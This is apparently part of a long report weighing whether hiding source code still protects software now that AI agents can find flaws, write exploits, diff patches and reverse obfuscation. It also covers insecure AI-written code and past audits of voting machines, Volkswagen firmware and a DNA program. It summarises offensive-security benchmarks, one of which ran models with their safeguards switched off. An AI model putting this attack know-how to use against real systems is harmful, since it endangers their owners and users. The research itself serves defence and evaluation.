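### Attackers who can only send requests

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, studied the kind of flaw that lets one dental patient see another's appointment. They collected 132 flaws from real open-source software, each of which let a user make an ordinary request to do something they had no right to do. In Graylog, a program for managing log files, a user with read-only rights could create an access token for an administrator's account.

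Six AI agents tried to find each flaw twice, once with only the running application and once with the source as well. Each attempt was limited to 20 minutes and $5. The agents found the flaw in 11.1% of attempts without the source and 18.1% with it. If every attempt without the source has an independent 11.1% chance of success, an attacker needs about 1.7 of them to match one attempt with the source, because 1 − (1 − 0.111)^1.7 is about 0.18. That suggests a λ of 1.7. The true figure is probably higher, because attempts are not independent and some flaws may be impossible to find without the source.

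The source helped only moderately because the hard part was often working out who should be denied what. The agent never did so in 35% of the failures. Such rules may be no clearer in the source code than in the running application. For example, nothing in the dental program's code indicates that patients may see only their own appointments.

Knowing the name of the software helped more than having its source. The researchers had removed product names and other identifying details so that agents couldn't recall known flaws. When they restored those details for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21% to 41%. A one-off program like the dental practice's has no public history for a model to recall, but Cal.com's product does, and closing its code can't remove what existing models have already learned.

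David and Gervais (2026), in *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks*, found a larger effect. Across 600 runs, agents found and demonstrated the flaw 67.0% of the time when they had the source and 32.7% of the time when they could only send requests, which gives a λ of about 2.8. The study used older models and 20 small, purpose-written programs, each with one flaw. An agent can read all of a small program, so the source may help it more there than in a large application. The dental program is also small, so the higher λ may fit it better.

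Neither experiment included an owner monitoring the software for attacks. On a live service, an agent that sends hundreds of unusual requests may set off an alarm or be blocked, which would raise λ further. Such detection helps a company with a security team much more than a dental practice where nobody looks at the logs.

### Attackers who have the binary

The clearest test of installed software used 13 open-source Android apps. In *MobileCybench*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave five AI agents either an obfuscated copy of each app or the same copy plus the source. The agents attacked each app from a malicious app on the same phone and, where possible, from an ordinary account on the app's server. Each combination of agent, app and attack type counted as a success if either of two attempts broke one of the app's security rules. The agents succeeded in 36 of 125 combinations without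 the source and 41 of 125 with it, which gives a λ of only about 1.2.

That figure understates the source's value, because each combination counted only once, no matter how many flaws the agent could have found. The agents found 17 distinct flaws with the source and 12 without it. Seven appeared only with the source and two only without it. The source made little difference for most flaws, but the agents may have needed it to find a few. The models may also have seen these apps' public code during training, and Android apps are easier to decompile than most compiled programs. Two of the five agents often refused to take part, which may have hidden some of the source's effect.

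*Veritas* (2026) reports a smaller experiment on 20 memory faults in compiled programs. The coding agent Claude Code found seven from the source, or five when the researchers gave it extra instructions for security reviews. It also found five from binaries without names, with different extra instructions. Veritas, a system built to search binaries, found 18. The better tool therefore more than made up for the missing source, although the researchers had compiled the programs in a way that keeps binaries relatively easy to read.

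| Experiment | What the agent had instead of the source | Success with the source | Success without it | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David and Gervais | Requests only | 67.0% | 32.7% | 2.8 |
| Yang, Xu and colleagues | Requests only | 18.1% | 11.1% | 1.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Obfuscated app | 32.8% | 28.8% | 1.2 |
| *Veritas* (Claude Code only) | Binary without names | 25% to 35% | 25% | 1.0 to 1.5 |

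All four experiments used open-source programs or programs written for the test. Few people outside Microsoft could run the same comparison on Windows, but *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI agents find flaws in it without the source. The researchers gave agents the binaries of 12 parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked for flaws that would crash it. The agents found 146 that still worked on a version of Windows released nine months later. The AI usage cost about $53,500, or about $370 for each of those flaws.

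The best of the seven models compared, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, found 116 flaws at $37 each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download, found only 19, but at $11 each. GPT-6 Sol kept finding flaws throughout its budget, with 51 in the first third, 22 in the second and 43 in the last.

Microsoft publishes the names of many functions in these binaries, which most vendors don't do. When the researchers removed the names, GPT-6 Sol found 44 flaws instead of an average of 70. With the names, it had found 46 after half the budget, so removing them roughly doubled the work. The researchers ran this test only once, and the drop came entirely from the parts of Windows that handle disks and files. Still, it is one of the few direct measurements of extra work. Source code contains much more than names, so λ for a large program shipped without names may well be above 2.

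Finding a flaw is also easier than using it. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026) describes two general-purpose agents that found 49 and 61 of 64 flawed functions in closed-source Windows components. Neither agent produced a working demonstration of any of 40 such flaws, while a specialised system using the same models demonstrated 23 and 27. Hiding the source may therefore hinder attackers more at this later stage than the results for finding flaws suggest.

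### What Mythos found in open and closed programs

Anthropic has described its own searches for flaws in programs with and without their source code. With the source, Claude Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Cal.com's chief executive later cited. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the flaw was in the code that tracks which data another computer has received. An unlikely combination of values made OpenBSD write to a list entry that no longer existed, so a stranger could crash the machine over the network.

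The researchers ran about a thousand searches of OpenBSD for less than $20,000 and got several dozen other findings. The search that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which search would succeed. For about $10,000, the model also found several flaws in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. One had been there for 16 years, even though FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested programs in the world.

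For closed programs, the researchers had Mythos first reconstruct plausible source code from the binary, then search that code for flaws and check suspected ones against the binary. It found flaws in closed browsers and operating systems, including some that gave full control of smartphones and others that could crash servers remotely.

The account doesn't report search counts or costs for the closed programs, so it can't provide a value for λ. But it shows that a determined user of such a model can work around missing source code. The reconstruction doesn't have to be perfect, since an agent may identify a vulnerability without recovering the original names or source code (*The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, 2026).

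Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken defences that work through "friction rather than hard barriers", because a model can do the tedious work that puts people off. Hiding the source of an installed program is mostly friction, whereas a long random password is a hard barrier as long as nobody can read it in the code.

### Scrambling the binary

A vendor can make a program harder to analyse by obfuscating it before shipping it. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes tests of this defence against Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The researchers hid a password check in a small program and scrambled it in different ways with Tigress, an academic obfuscation tool. The model had to recover the password by reading the binary without running it.

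Without obfuscation, the model completed the task in two minutes for $0.43. One technique, which translates the program into instructions for an invented machine, raised the time to 25 minutes and the cost to $6.00, but the model still succeeded. It solved 8 of the 20 versions that the researchers could score, but none of the 7 with the heaviest combinations of techniques.

The researchers then used the same model to invent new obfuscation aimed at AI, within a one-week project. One design wrapped the password check in 100,000 layers of encryption. The program decrypted itself in about a twentieth of a second, while the model spent 56 minutes and reached its $10 limit without recovering the password. Another design scattered the check among 3,000 similar functions. The model solved the first version in under 12 minutes, but failed on an improved version after 46 minutes and $8.83.

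These results suggest a much higher λ than the Android experiment, in which ordinary obfuscation hardly protected the apps. However, the model had a small budget and, unlike a real attacker, couldn't run the program. Elastic Security Labs expects this kind of advantage to be short-lived, and one of its writers doubts that its deceptive designs would delay a skilled human for five minutes. Obfuscation seems more useful against someone cheaply scanning thousands of programs than against someone trying to break into one particular program.

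Hiding the source also makes oversight harder. A customer's security firm that receives only the scrambled binary faces the same obstacles as an attacker, and probably has a smaller budget than a criminal who expects a large reward.

### Passwords left in public code

For some faults, a λ of 2 or 3 is far too low. For example, the dental program's test account has a long password that nobody could guess, but publishing the code would let anyone read it.

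British public bodies have made the same mistake. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, reports on a study in which Chris Nesbitt-Smith, of the security firm ControlPlane, used Claude models to scan 349 public codebases from 33 organisations. He found problems in two thirds of them. The Planning Inspectorate, which decides planning appeals, had left a working Microsoft login credential in public view for 18 months. The credential gave access to all of the inspectorate's SharePoint sites, where staff keep shared documents.

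The two-thirds figure combines leaked credentials with other potential vulnerabilities, so it doesn't show how often publication caused the danger. Publication clearly did so in the case of the Planning Inspectorate's credential, which supports NHS England's worry that public repositories disclose more than program code. The case is much weaker support for keeping repositories closed. The owner has to replace a leaked credential anyway, and the Government Digital Service requires departments to keep credentials out of private repositories too.

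### Fixes as clues

As Aitel and Geer warned, attackers can find a flaw by comparing a program before and after its repair. In an open-source project, they may be able to do this before most users can install the repair. The owner of a closed program avoids that early exposure but eventually has to send customers the repaired binary.

*CyberBinGym* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI agents learn from comparing a program's binaries from before and after a repair. The agents received these binaries for 100 known flaws in 53 open-source projects, without source code or any description of the flaw. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6, triggered the flaw in 88 cases and gained control of a test server in 20. An attempt took about two hours and cost $28 on average. The researchers had special access to the models with the safeguards switched off, so an ordinary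 customer would probably have had more trouble.

In a separate test on 20 of the flaws, Codex triggered 11 with only the old binary and 18 with both the old and repaired binaries. Successful break-ins rose from two to five. The agent used the repaired binary to locate the faulty code and check that it had found the right flaw.

These results bear on Rescorla's suggestion that the owner of a closed program could include a repair in a routine update without announcing it. In the experiment, the typical update changed about 1,000 lines of source across about 30 files, and the agents usually found the flaw anyway. The agents knew there was a flaw to find, which a real attacker wouldn't know. But at $28 an attempt, an attacker could afford to examine every update to an important program.

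Mythos is also good at exploiting flaws that already have a public fix. Carlini and colleagues gave it a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. One of the more complex attacks took less than a day and cost under $2,000, whereas such work used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks.

Many users are much slower than that. Almost two months after Heartbleed was announced, 3% of the most popular secure websites still had the flaw, according to an older study cited by Wijayadi and colleagues. For installed software, getting customers to update quickly may now matter more than hiding the source. Standard protections added during compilation also help. When the researchers switched these on for the 20 flaws that Codex had exploited, it succeeded with only two.

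### What defenders gain from the same tools

Owners can search their own code with the same models. Zhang and colleagues note that Mozilla credited Mythos with finding 271 vulnerabilities for a single release of Firefox, while in 2025 Mozilla had usually shipped 20 to 30 security fixes a month. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers can remove flaws before shipping code. They compare AI to fuzzing, which tests a program with huge numbers of random inputs and is now a standard defence, though people once feared it would mainly help attackers. They also warn that attackers may have the advantage during the transition.

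Even a closed vendor that searches its own source won't find everything. Microsoft had the source of Windows and, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), was one of roughly 50 organisations with early access to Mythos. Yet Kim and colleagues, working from the binaries, found 146 flaws that were still in Windows about five months after Mythos was announced. Microsoft may have known about some of them and prioritised worse ones, since many would only crash the computer or reveal parts of its memory.

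Valsorda argues that keeping vulnerability reports confidential matters much less than it used to, because attackers can ask their own model to find the same flaw. Attackers, like defenders, must also sort real flaws from false alarms. If he is right, keeping a known flaw secret gives the software's owner little extra time to fix it.

The experiments support him on easy flaws. In the Android tests, three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. But models often missed harder flaws. In 77 of 110 cases where a model found a new Windows flaw, another model had already looked at the same function and never reported a flaw there. A confidential report of such a flaw could still save an attacker a lot of searching.

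Keeping a flaw's details secret also seems to matter less once a patch is out. Wijayadi and colleagues gave some agents a written description of the flaw as well as both binaries. On 50 flaws, Codex did slightly worse with the description than without it. An owner therefore gains little by withholding the details after releasing the patch, but may still gain by keeping a hard-to-find flaw secret until the patch is ready.

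### Shipped software

For software that customers install, a reasonable estimate of λ is between 1 and 2, and perhaps somewhat more for a large program with no names left in the binary. The company in the earlier example needed 30 days to find and repair a flaw, while an attacker with the source needed 10 to find it. If λ is 2, an attacker without the source needs 20 days, which is still sooner than the company's repair. Secrecy would change the outcome only if the company took between 10 and 20 days, because a faster company would repair the flaw in time even with its code public, and a slower one would be too late even with its code hidden.

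In Anderson's model, a λ below 2 also makes publishing the code safer than hiding it if strangers search it as much as the owner does.

Whatever the value of λ, hiding the source protects a shipped program only until the next patch, when attackers can compare the old and new binaries to find what was fixed. A vendor whose customers are slow to install patches may gain more from automatic updates than from secrecy.

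### Hosted services

Secrecy delays attackers longer when the software is a hosted service. With a λ between 1.7 and 2.8, the same attacker would need 17 to 28 days, and longer if the owner notices and blocks suspicious requests. Attackers also have no binaries to compare after a repair. A company that repairs flaws within two weeks would finish before the attacker if its code were hidden, but not if it were public.

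These averages obscure how much λ differs between the dental program's two faults. It is close to 1 for the missing check but very large for the test account, until the practice removes that fault by deleting the account.

The advantage of having the source may also shrink as models improve. In tests by Yang, Xu and colleagues, access to the source raised the weakest agent's success rate from 1.5% to 7.6%, a fivefold increase, and the strongest agent's from 19.7% to 26.5%, an increase of about a third. The relative gain didn't fall steadily with ability, since GPT-5.4, one of the better models, more than doubled its success rate with the source. The researchers also tried a much newer model, GPT-6 Astra, on ten of the hardest flaws, but its provider's safeguards blocked every attempt.

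## What flaws does AI-generated code have, and does secrecy cover them?

AI systems now write code that usually works, but most of it is still insecure in tests built around past vulnerabilities. Many of its most common faults, such as a page that sends back more data than it should, are visible from outside the program, so hiding the code does least to protect against them.

### How often the code is insecure

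For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one, and asked six AI agents to write the missing code. Each task had three versions, with the missing code ranging from a single function to a large part of the program. The instructions described what the code had to do but never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and ran the original kind of attack against the running program.

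The agents wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks, but code that both worked and withstood the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the best result. Each task comes from a place where somebody had already made a serious mistake, and the researchers favoured complicated cases, so these results don't mean that three quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable.

Adding one sentence that asked for secure code helped three of the four agents the researchers retested. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. The dental manager could add such a sentence without knowing any programming, but on tasks like these the code would still fail more often than not.

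Comparing AI with human programmers requires giving both the same task. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, took 787,562 functions from public projects and had AI models write their own version of each from its description. They then ran a scanner that looks for patterns associated with vulnerabilities. In Python, it flagged 5.6% of the human functions and 5.7% to 8.0% of the AI ones, depending on the model. In Java, it flagged 3.0% of the human functions and 6.1% to 19.6% of the AI ones. In C, the human code had the most findings in total, half of them possible buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data. But the AI functions were much shorter, and by a rough calculation they had more findings per line even in C.

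That comparison slightly favors the public code, because people may have corrected it over the years, while the AI code was a first draft. Most of the models are also old now. None of these tests of current agents had people do the same work, so it is unclear whether a good agent writes less secure code than an ordinary programmer. Aitel and Geer wrote in 2025 that experts no longer knew whether AI-generated code was safer or riskier, and that is still roughly true.

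### Are newer models better?

The older figures are mainly of historical interest. Wu and colleagues cite 2021 research in which about 40% of AI completions in security-sensitive situations were vulnerable. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) describes BaxBench, a 2025 test in which researchers could break into around half of the AI-written web applications that worked correctly. *Broken by Default* (2026) found that an average of 55.8% of outputs were vulnerable across seven models, including GPT-4o and others that have since been replaced. The tasks differ too much for these numbers to show a trend.

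The *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, is more useful because it gives successive models the same 200 tasks from open-source Python projects. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 running in Claude Code produced working code in 45.3% of tasks and code that both worked and was secure in 6.1%. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 reached 87.2% and 37.4% in the same tool in September. Part of the gain in security comes from more of the code working, but the secure share of working solutions also rose, from about 13% to 43%.

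A model that is good at writing working code isn't guaranteed to write secure code. In the same coding tool, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each got 84.9% of the tasks to work, but 11.2% were also secure for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.0% for GPT-5.5.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) seems to contradict this progress. Veracode, which sells code security products, found an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models, and that average has hardly moved in four years. However, the average can hide progress by the best models. GPT-5.5 passed 68% of the latest tests, while six of the eleven new models passed only 50% to 53%. Newer models have improved, but someone who orders a program from an app builder may not know which model will write it.

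Code from better models also needs checking. Haynes estimated that Fable 5.1's secure solutions cost about $10 each to produce, but reviewing the whole run would cost about $7,800 in human time, because nobody can tell which solutions are secure without reading them all.

### Which faults the agents leave in

Wu and colleagues grouped the vulnerabilities in their study into eight families. The table gives the results for seven, with an example of how each might look in the dental program.

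| Kind of flaw | What it might look like in the dental program | Attempts that worked and avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | A very long surname overwrites other data in memory | 34.3% |
| Paths and files | A patient downloads a file from outside the folder of letters | 24.3% |
| Injection | Text typed into the search box runs as a command | 23.9% |
| Access control | A patient opens someone else's appointment | 18.3% |
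| Input validation | The program accepts an appointment of minus two hours | 14.6% |
| Forged server requests | A patient supplies a link, and the server fetches a private page from it | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | The appointment page also sends the browser the patient's full record | 0.7% |

The last two rows are based on only seven and eight vulnerabilities, but the results are very poor. The agents succeeded in one of 144 attempts at the information-exposure tasks.

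According to the researchers, the agents do best when the defence is part of writing good code, such as checking that a surname fits the space reserved for it. They do worst when the defence depends on a policy nobody has stated, such as who may see a patient's record. The reminder about security hardly helped with the last two rows, since it didn't tell the agents which data to withhold or which addresses to refuse.

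This matters for secrecy because an attacker can often test for a missing policy by using the program. A patient who opens the browser's built-in inspection tools can see everything the server has sent, including a medical record that the page doesn't display, and doesn't need to know why the server sent it.

### When AI writes the repair

Hiding code is meant to give the owner time for repairs, so it matters whether those repairs work. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the password-manager company's test of patches that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six vulnerabilities in open-source software, including Linux and the Chrome browser. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, explained in *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026) that they wanted serious flaws less than two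 months old, so that the models would not have seen the fixes in training.

Each model wrote 540 patches for each flaw, 6,480 in all. The researchers threw out 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the official repair, and sorted the rest by outcome:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
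| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The statement that half of the patches don't work refers to the last row. Patches in the middle row sometimes rejected valid input as well as malicious input. In the dental program, such a patch might stop patients with an apostrophe in their name from logging in.

Even the successful patches were often fragile. More than a third of those in the first two rows blocked a route to the dangerous code but left the code in place. In Spring AI, a toolkit for adding AI features to Java programs, the unsafe component could run text that users typed. The models often neutralised certain characters in that text, so an attacker who phrased the input differently might still get through. A proper repair would have replaced the component with a restricted one.

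The test was deliberately difficult. Some prompts gave the models false information about the cause of the flaw or the right repair, as a confused bug report might. The share of clean repairs was 31% with only correct information and 15% with false information. All six flaws needed changes in several places, and the models ran at their default settings, which 1Password acknowledges may have limited their performance. The results are therefore weak evidence about simple repairs, such as adding the missing check to the dental program, or about models released since. The published account gives no figures for human programmers on the same flaws.

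Still, they weaken the assumption, in the argument for secrecy, that a company benefits from patching a flaw before an attacker finds it. The company gains nothing if the patch leaves the flaw open. With installed software, the patch may even show the attacker where to find a flaw that can still be exploited. Outsiders who can read the code may notice that a repair is incomplete, but hiding the code leaves that job to the owner.

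### Can an attacker guess the code?

Hiding code may protect very little if the same model writes programs for thousands of customers. Without seeing the source code of a dental clinic's appointment program, an attacker could ask the model to write a similar program, look for flaws in it, and try them on the clinic's program.

Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*. They had six models write web applications, ran scanners on the code, and made a table for each model showing which vulnerabilities tended to accompany which visible features, such as a login form or a file upload. They then used the model's table to predict, from a new application's visible features alone, what the scanners would find in its hidden code.

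The predictions were fairly good. One scanner found at least one of the predicted flaws in 69.4% of the applications, compared with 10.1% for the same number of random guesses. With another scanner, the figures were 72.5% and 20.3%. About 20 sample programs were enough to build a useful table, and the study cost $419 in AI use.

But random guessing is a weak baseline, because an experienced attacker would check the login form for common faults whoever had written it. When the researchers used the wrong model's table, they still found about three quarters as many of the flaws as with the right one. Much of what the tables captured was therefore common to AI-written web applications in general. The method also predicts the kinds of flaw that a scanner would report, some of which no attacker could exploit.

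The models also didn't write the same program every time. When the researchers reworded a request, their measure of how much the same flaws recurred ranged from 12% to 36%, depending on the model. An attacker who doesn't know the manager's exact request would probably get a program that has some of the same weaknesses but differs in many details.

Other evidence supports this. Improta and colleagues found that AI-written code resembles other AI-written code more than it resembles human code, and that its structure is more repetitive even after they removed the names. Wu and colleagues' six agents all failed on the same 252 of the 450 tasks. Some agents also reproduced open-source code from memory, including the vulnerability, so an attacker can find the flaw in the public original. Such copying is more likely when an agent is rebuilding part of a well-known project, as in this test, than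 when it is writing a web page for a dentist.

Flaws also repeat within a program. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave five agents 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, each in two versions. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version but not in the other. Without the check in the similar code, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 91% to 42%. The gap was only 7.8 points when the secure or insecure code belonged to separate web applications in neighbouring folders. An attacker who finds one flaw in a hidden program can therefore make a better guess at where others are. For example, someone who can open other patients' appointments has reason to try their invoices next.

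Invented package names are the clearest mistake that AI models make repeatedly. Programs usually download ready-made components, called packages, from public registries, and AI-generated code sometimes names packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish malicious code under one of these names, and it then runs on the machine of anyone who installs the package as the model instructed.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models the same programming questions and collected almost 200,000 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names in the answers did not exist, and 104 of the invented names came from all five models. An attacker could collect such names for an estimated $1,160 without seeing any victim's code. Few people seem to be exploiting this yet, since only about 1% of the invented names had been registered six months later, and Churilov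 confirmed malware in just one of those. The test left out agents that look packages up before using them, and such checks would catch many of these errors.

AI-written code is therefore only partly guessable. Attackers can predict which kinds of flaw a program is likely to have, and sometimes an exact package name, but none of these researchers recovered a hidden program by asking a model for another copy. An attacker who had a model write twenty samples of the dental program might well think to try other appointment numbers. The samples would be much less likely to reveal the test account's password, unless the model tends to choose the same password each time, which these researchers didn't measure.

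### Two exposed applications

In practice, attackers may not need to guess. Lovable, like Base44, builds apps for people who don't write code. In the spring of 2025, Matt Palmer and a colleague, both of the rival company Replit, scanned 1,645 apps made with Lovable and found 170 that let strangers read users' information, such as names and email addresses.

In these apps, the user's browser sends requests directly to an online database. That is safe only if the database has rules about who may read each record, and in the exposed apps those rules were missing or too weak. The researchers could see the requests in their own browsers and change them to retrieve other people's records, without needing any private source code. Lovable lets its customers see the code, but the researchers couldn't tell from the scan how many of the 170 owners had looked at it or would have noticed a missing rule.

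Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had a similar fault. The security firm Wiz reported in February 2026 that anyone could read and change the site's database, which held private messages, some 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million login tokens for agents. Wiz found the database's address and access key in the JavaScript that the site sent to every visitor. Such a key is meant to be public, but only if the database has rules limiting what someone with the key can do, and Moltbook's database had no such rules.

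Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had announced that he wrote none of its code. He may have read some of it, but that would not necessarily have helped, because the fault was a protection missing from the database. Keeping the server's code secret didn't help either, because the browser has to receive its part of the program to display the site.

### Which flaws secrecy delays

Hiding the source gives almost no protection to an open database or a page that sends too much data, because an attacker only has to look at the data they receive. It helps little more when a numbered record lacks an access check. Other flaws in access rules can be subtler. In the experiment with 132 authorisation flaws, agents without the source needed roughly 1.7 times as many attempts, partly because a large application has many kinds of user and many actions that each may take.

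Secrecy also does little to protect components with known vulnerabilities. Hiding the source can conceal which components a service uses, but once someone has published an attack on a popular component, a criminal can try it on thousands of services to see where it works. If customers install the software, attackers can often identify its components from the binary.

Secrecy helps more with errors that appear only under an unusual combination of conditions, such as Cal.com's sign-up fault. A memory fault in a hosted service may also need an input so specific that an attacker without the code would have to send a great many requests to find it. Secrecy gives the longest protection to a password left in the code.

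The dental practice may never have anyone search its source code for these hidden errors, but it can test for the more visible faults as easily as an attacker can. In an afternoon, someone with two patient accounts could log in to one and try to open the other's appointments.

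## What have outside readers found that testing missed?

A tester needs only two patient accounts to find the dental program's missing check, but overseers also need to know whether a program does what its maker says and treats people lawfully, and whether someone it harms can challenge the result. Over the past two decades, outsiders have examined the code or records of voting machines, diesel engines, forensic software and a national accounting system. People usually suspected a problem first because of strange behaviour. The code and records then helped investigators determine what had caused it, how many people it affected and whether anyone had intended it.

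Suppose the dental program also offers cancelled appointments to patients on a waiting list, and patients with public insurance suspect that they are rarely offered one. A consumer group could add pairs of invented patients to the list who differ only in their insurance, and show that the privately insured patient nearly always gets the offer. The source code might show that the program sorts the list by expected fee. Someone would have to read the manager's instructions to the AI system to find out whether the manager wanted this.

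### Voting machines

In 2003 the source code of a touch-screen voting machine leaked onto the internet. Its maker, Diebold, had voting systems in 37 US states, and testing laboratories had certified the machine without publishing their analyses. Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004) studied the nearly 50,000 lines of code in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*. Each voter received a smartcard, which the machine marked as cancelled after the voter had used it to vote. They found that the machine had no secure way to tell whether a card was genuine, so a voter could program a card that ignored the cancellation and vote repeatedly.

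An attacker or a determined tester could have worked this out without the source, for example by recording the messages between a real card and the machine. The code and its change history revealed more about how Diebold worked. Apparently, any programmer could alter any part of the program, and only one comment in the logs suggested that anyone had reviewed a change. The programmers had also taken a formula from a cryptography textbook that advises against using it for cryptography, which looks more like carelessness than fraud. Kohno and colleagues cautioned that source code gives an incomplete view of what its developers did and intended.

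In *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, a review for California, Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006) examined the part of Diebold's voting machine code that ran small programs from removable memory cards. Three members of the team read every line of one version and found 16 bugs. The bugs had no effect unless someone tampered with a card, so no test of the machine's normal functions would have revealed them. An attacker who did tamper with a card could have changed the vote totals. The reviewers wrote that only close study of the source code could have uncovered the bugs. That claim would be too strong today, since AI agents have found many flaws in Windows without its source code.

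Wagner and colleagues also found that Diebold's newer touch-screen machines came with a default encryption key that had appeared in a research paper two and a half years earlier. The key gave no protection where officials hadn't replaced it. Publication had exposed a weakness that the vendor then left in place, which is what defenders of secrecy fear.

In 2007 California's Secretary of State, Debra Bowen, commissioned university researchers to examine voting systems from Diebold and two other vendors. Some teams attacked the machines while others read the source code. Critics called the attacks unrealistic. Blaze (2007), in *California voting systems code review now released*, replied that the source code showed why the attacks had succeeded: the machines' security mechanisms didn't work. Blaze's team had reviewed a system with more than 800,000 lines of code in under two months, and most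 of the flaws it found were elementary mistakes.

The readers also found a problem that voters could hardly have noticed. Wagner explained in *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* that Diebold's touch-screen machine stored votes in a way that let officials recover the order in which people had cast them. An official who also knew the order of the voters could have worked out how each person voted. Bowen withdrew approval for the three systems and restored it under stricter conditions, according to the California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review*.

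Blaze doubted that even such a review could find a well-disguised backdoor, a secret way in that a developer leaves on purpose. The reviewers saw no sign of malice, but the machines had so many ordinary faults that a dishonest developer would have had little need for a backdoor.

### Volkswagen's engines

Regulators used to test cars' emissions mainly on rollers in a laboratory. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel Volkswagens on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxides at up to 35 times the American limit. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In September 2015 it admitted that its software detected the laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only during that test.

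The road tests had therefore exposed the cheating, and the company had confessed, before Contag, Li and colleagues published *How They Did It*, which explains how the cheating worked. They analysed the binary form of the firmware, the software inside the engine's computer, and built a tool to look for the same trick in other versions. The tool detected a potential "defeat device", the regulators' term for such software, in more than 400 of about 900 firmware images from an eight-year period. Road-testing that many versions would have been impractical. The researchers also found a second family of defeat devices in cars from Fiat Chrysler.

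The firmware was also evidence of intent. A faulty sensor might make an engine dirtier on the road, but code that compares a car's progress with the official test schedule is very unlikely to be there by accident. In *10 years of Dieselgate*, Domke and Burger describe taking apart the software of dozens of engine computers and finding suspicious logic that courts later ruled to be a defeat device in most cases.

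Establishing who had intended the trick was harder. Carmakers switched the code on by entering particular settings, according to UC San Diego, where several of the researchers worked. Someone who read the program without its settings could not have told whether a carmaker had switched the code on.

All these researchers could do their work without Volkswagen's permission because the company had shipped the binary in its cars. If the engines had taken their instructions from a hosted service, outsiders would have had no binary to analyze.

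### New York's DNA program

New York City's crime laboratory used its Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) in about 1,350 cases, starting in 2011. FST estimated whether a suspect's DNA was in a mixture from several people. It divided the probability of the evidence if the suspect had contributed by the probability if the suspect had not. A result above 1 is evidence that the suspect contributed, and a result below 1 is evidence against it. FST did this at up to 15 places in the DNA and multiplied the results.

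The laboratory refused to give defence lawyers the source code, and state judges would not order it to. Torres, a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, describes how a colleague built a new program from the same formulas and ran it on the laboratory's own test data. Its answers often matched FST's but sometimes differed, and the team couldn't tell which program was wrong. More testing would not have shown which, because nobody knows the correct ratio even for a mixture made in a laboratory.

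In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to show the code to the defence in one case. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function that the laboratory had never disclosed. The function removed a place from the calculation if the genetic variants found there made up at least 97% of those in any of four reference populations. If the ratios at three places are 10, 10 and 0.1, for example, they multiply to 10. Dropping the third place, the only one that favours the suspect, raises the result to 100.

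Caproni's order barred Adams from sharing the details, so defendants in other cases could not use them. She lifted the order in October 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code (ProPublica, *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*). Other researchers could then measure the function's effect.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019), in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, ran FST with and without the function and found that it removed data from 104 of the laboratory's 439 test mixtures. They compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them. By their detailed counts, FST wrongly pointed to a person 23 times in 28,000 comparisons, both with the function and without it. But some of those people differed between the two runs, and nine of the wrong results were above 10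 with the function, compared with five without it. The overall effect was small, but it could have mattered a great deal to a particular defendant.

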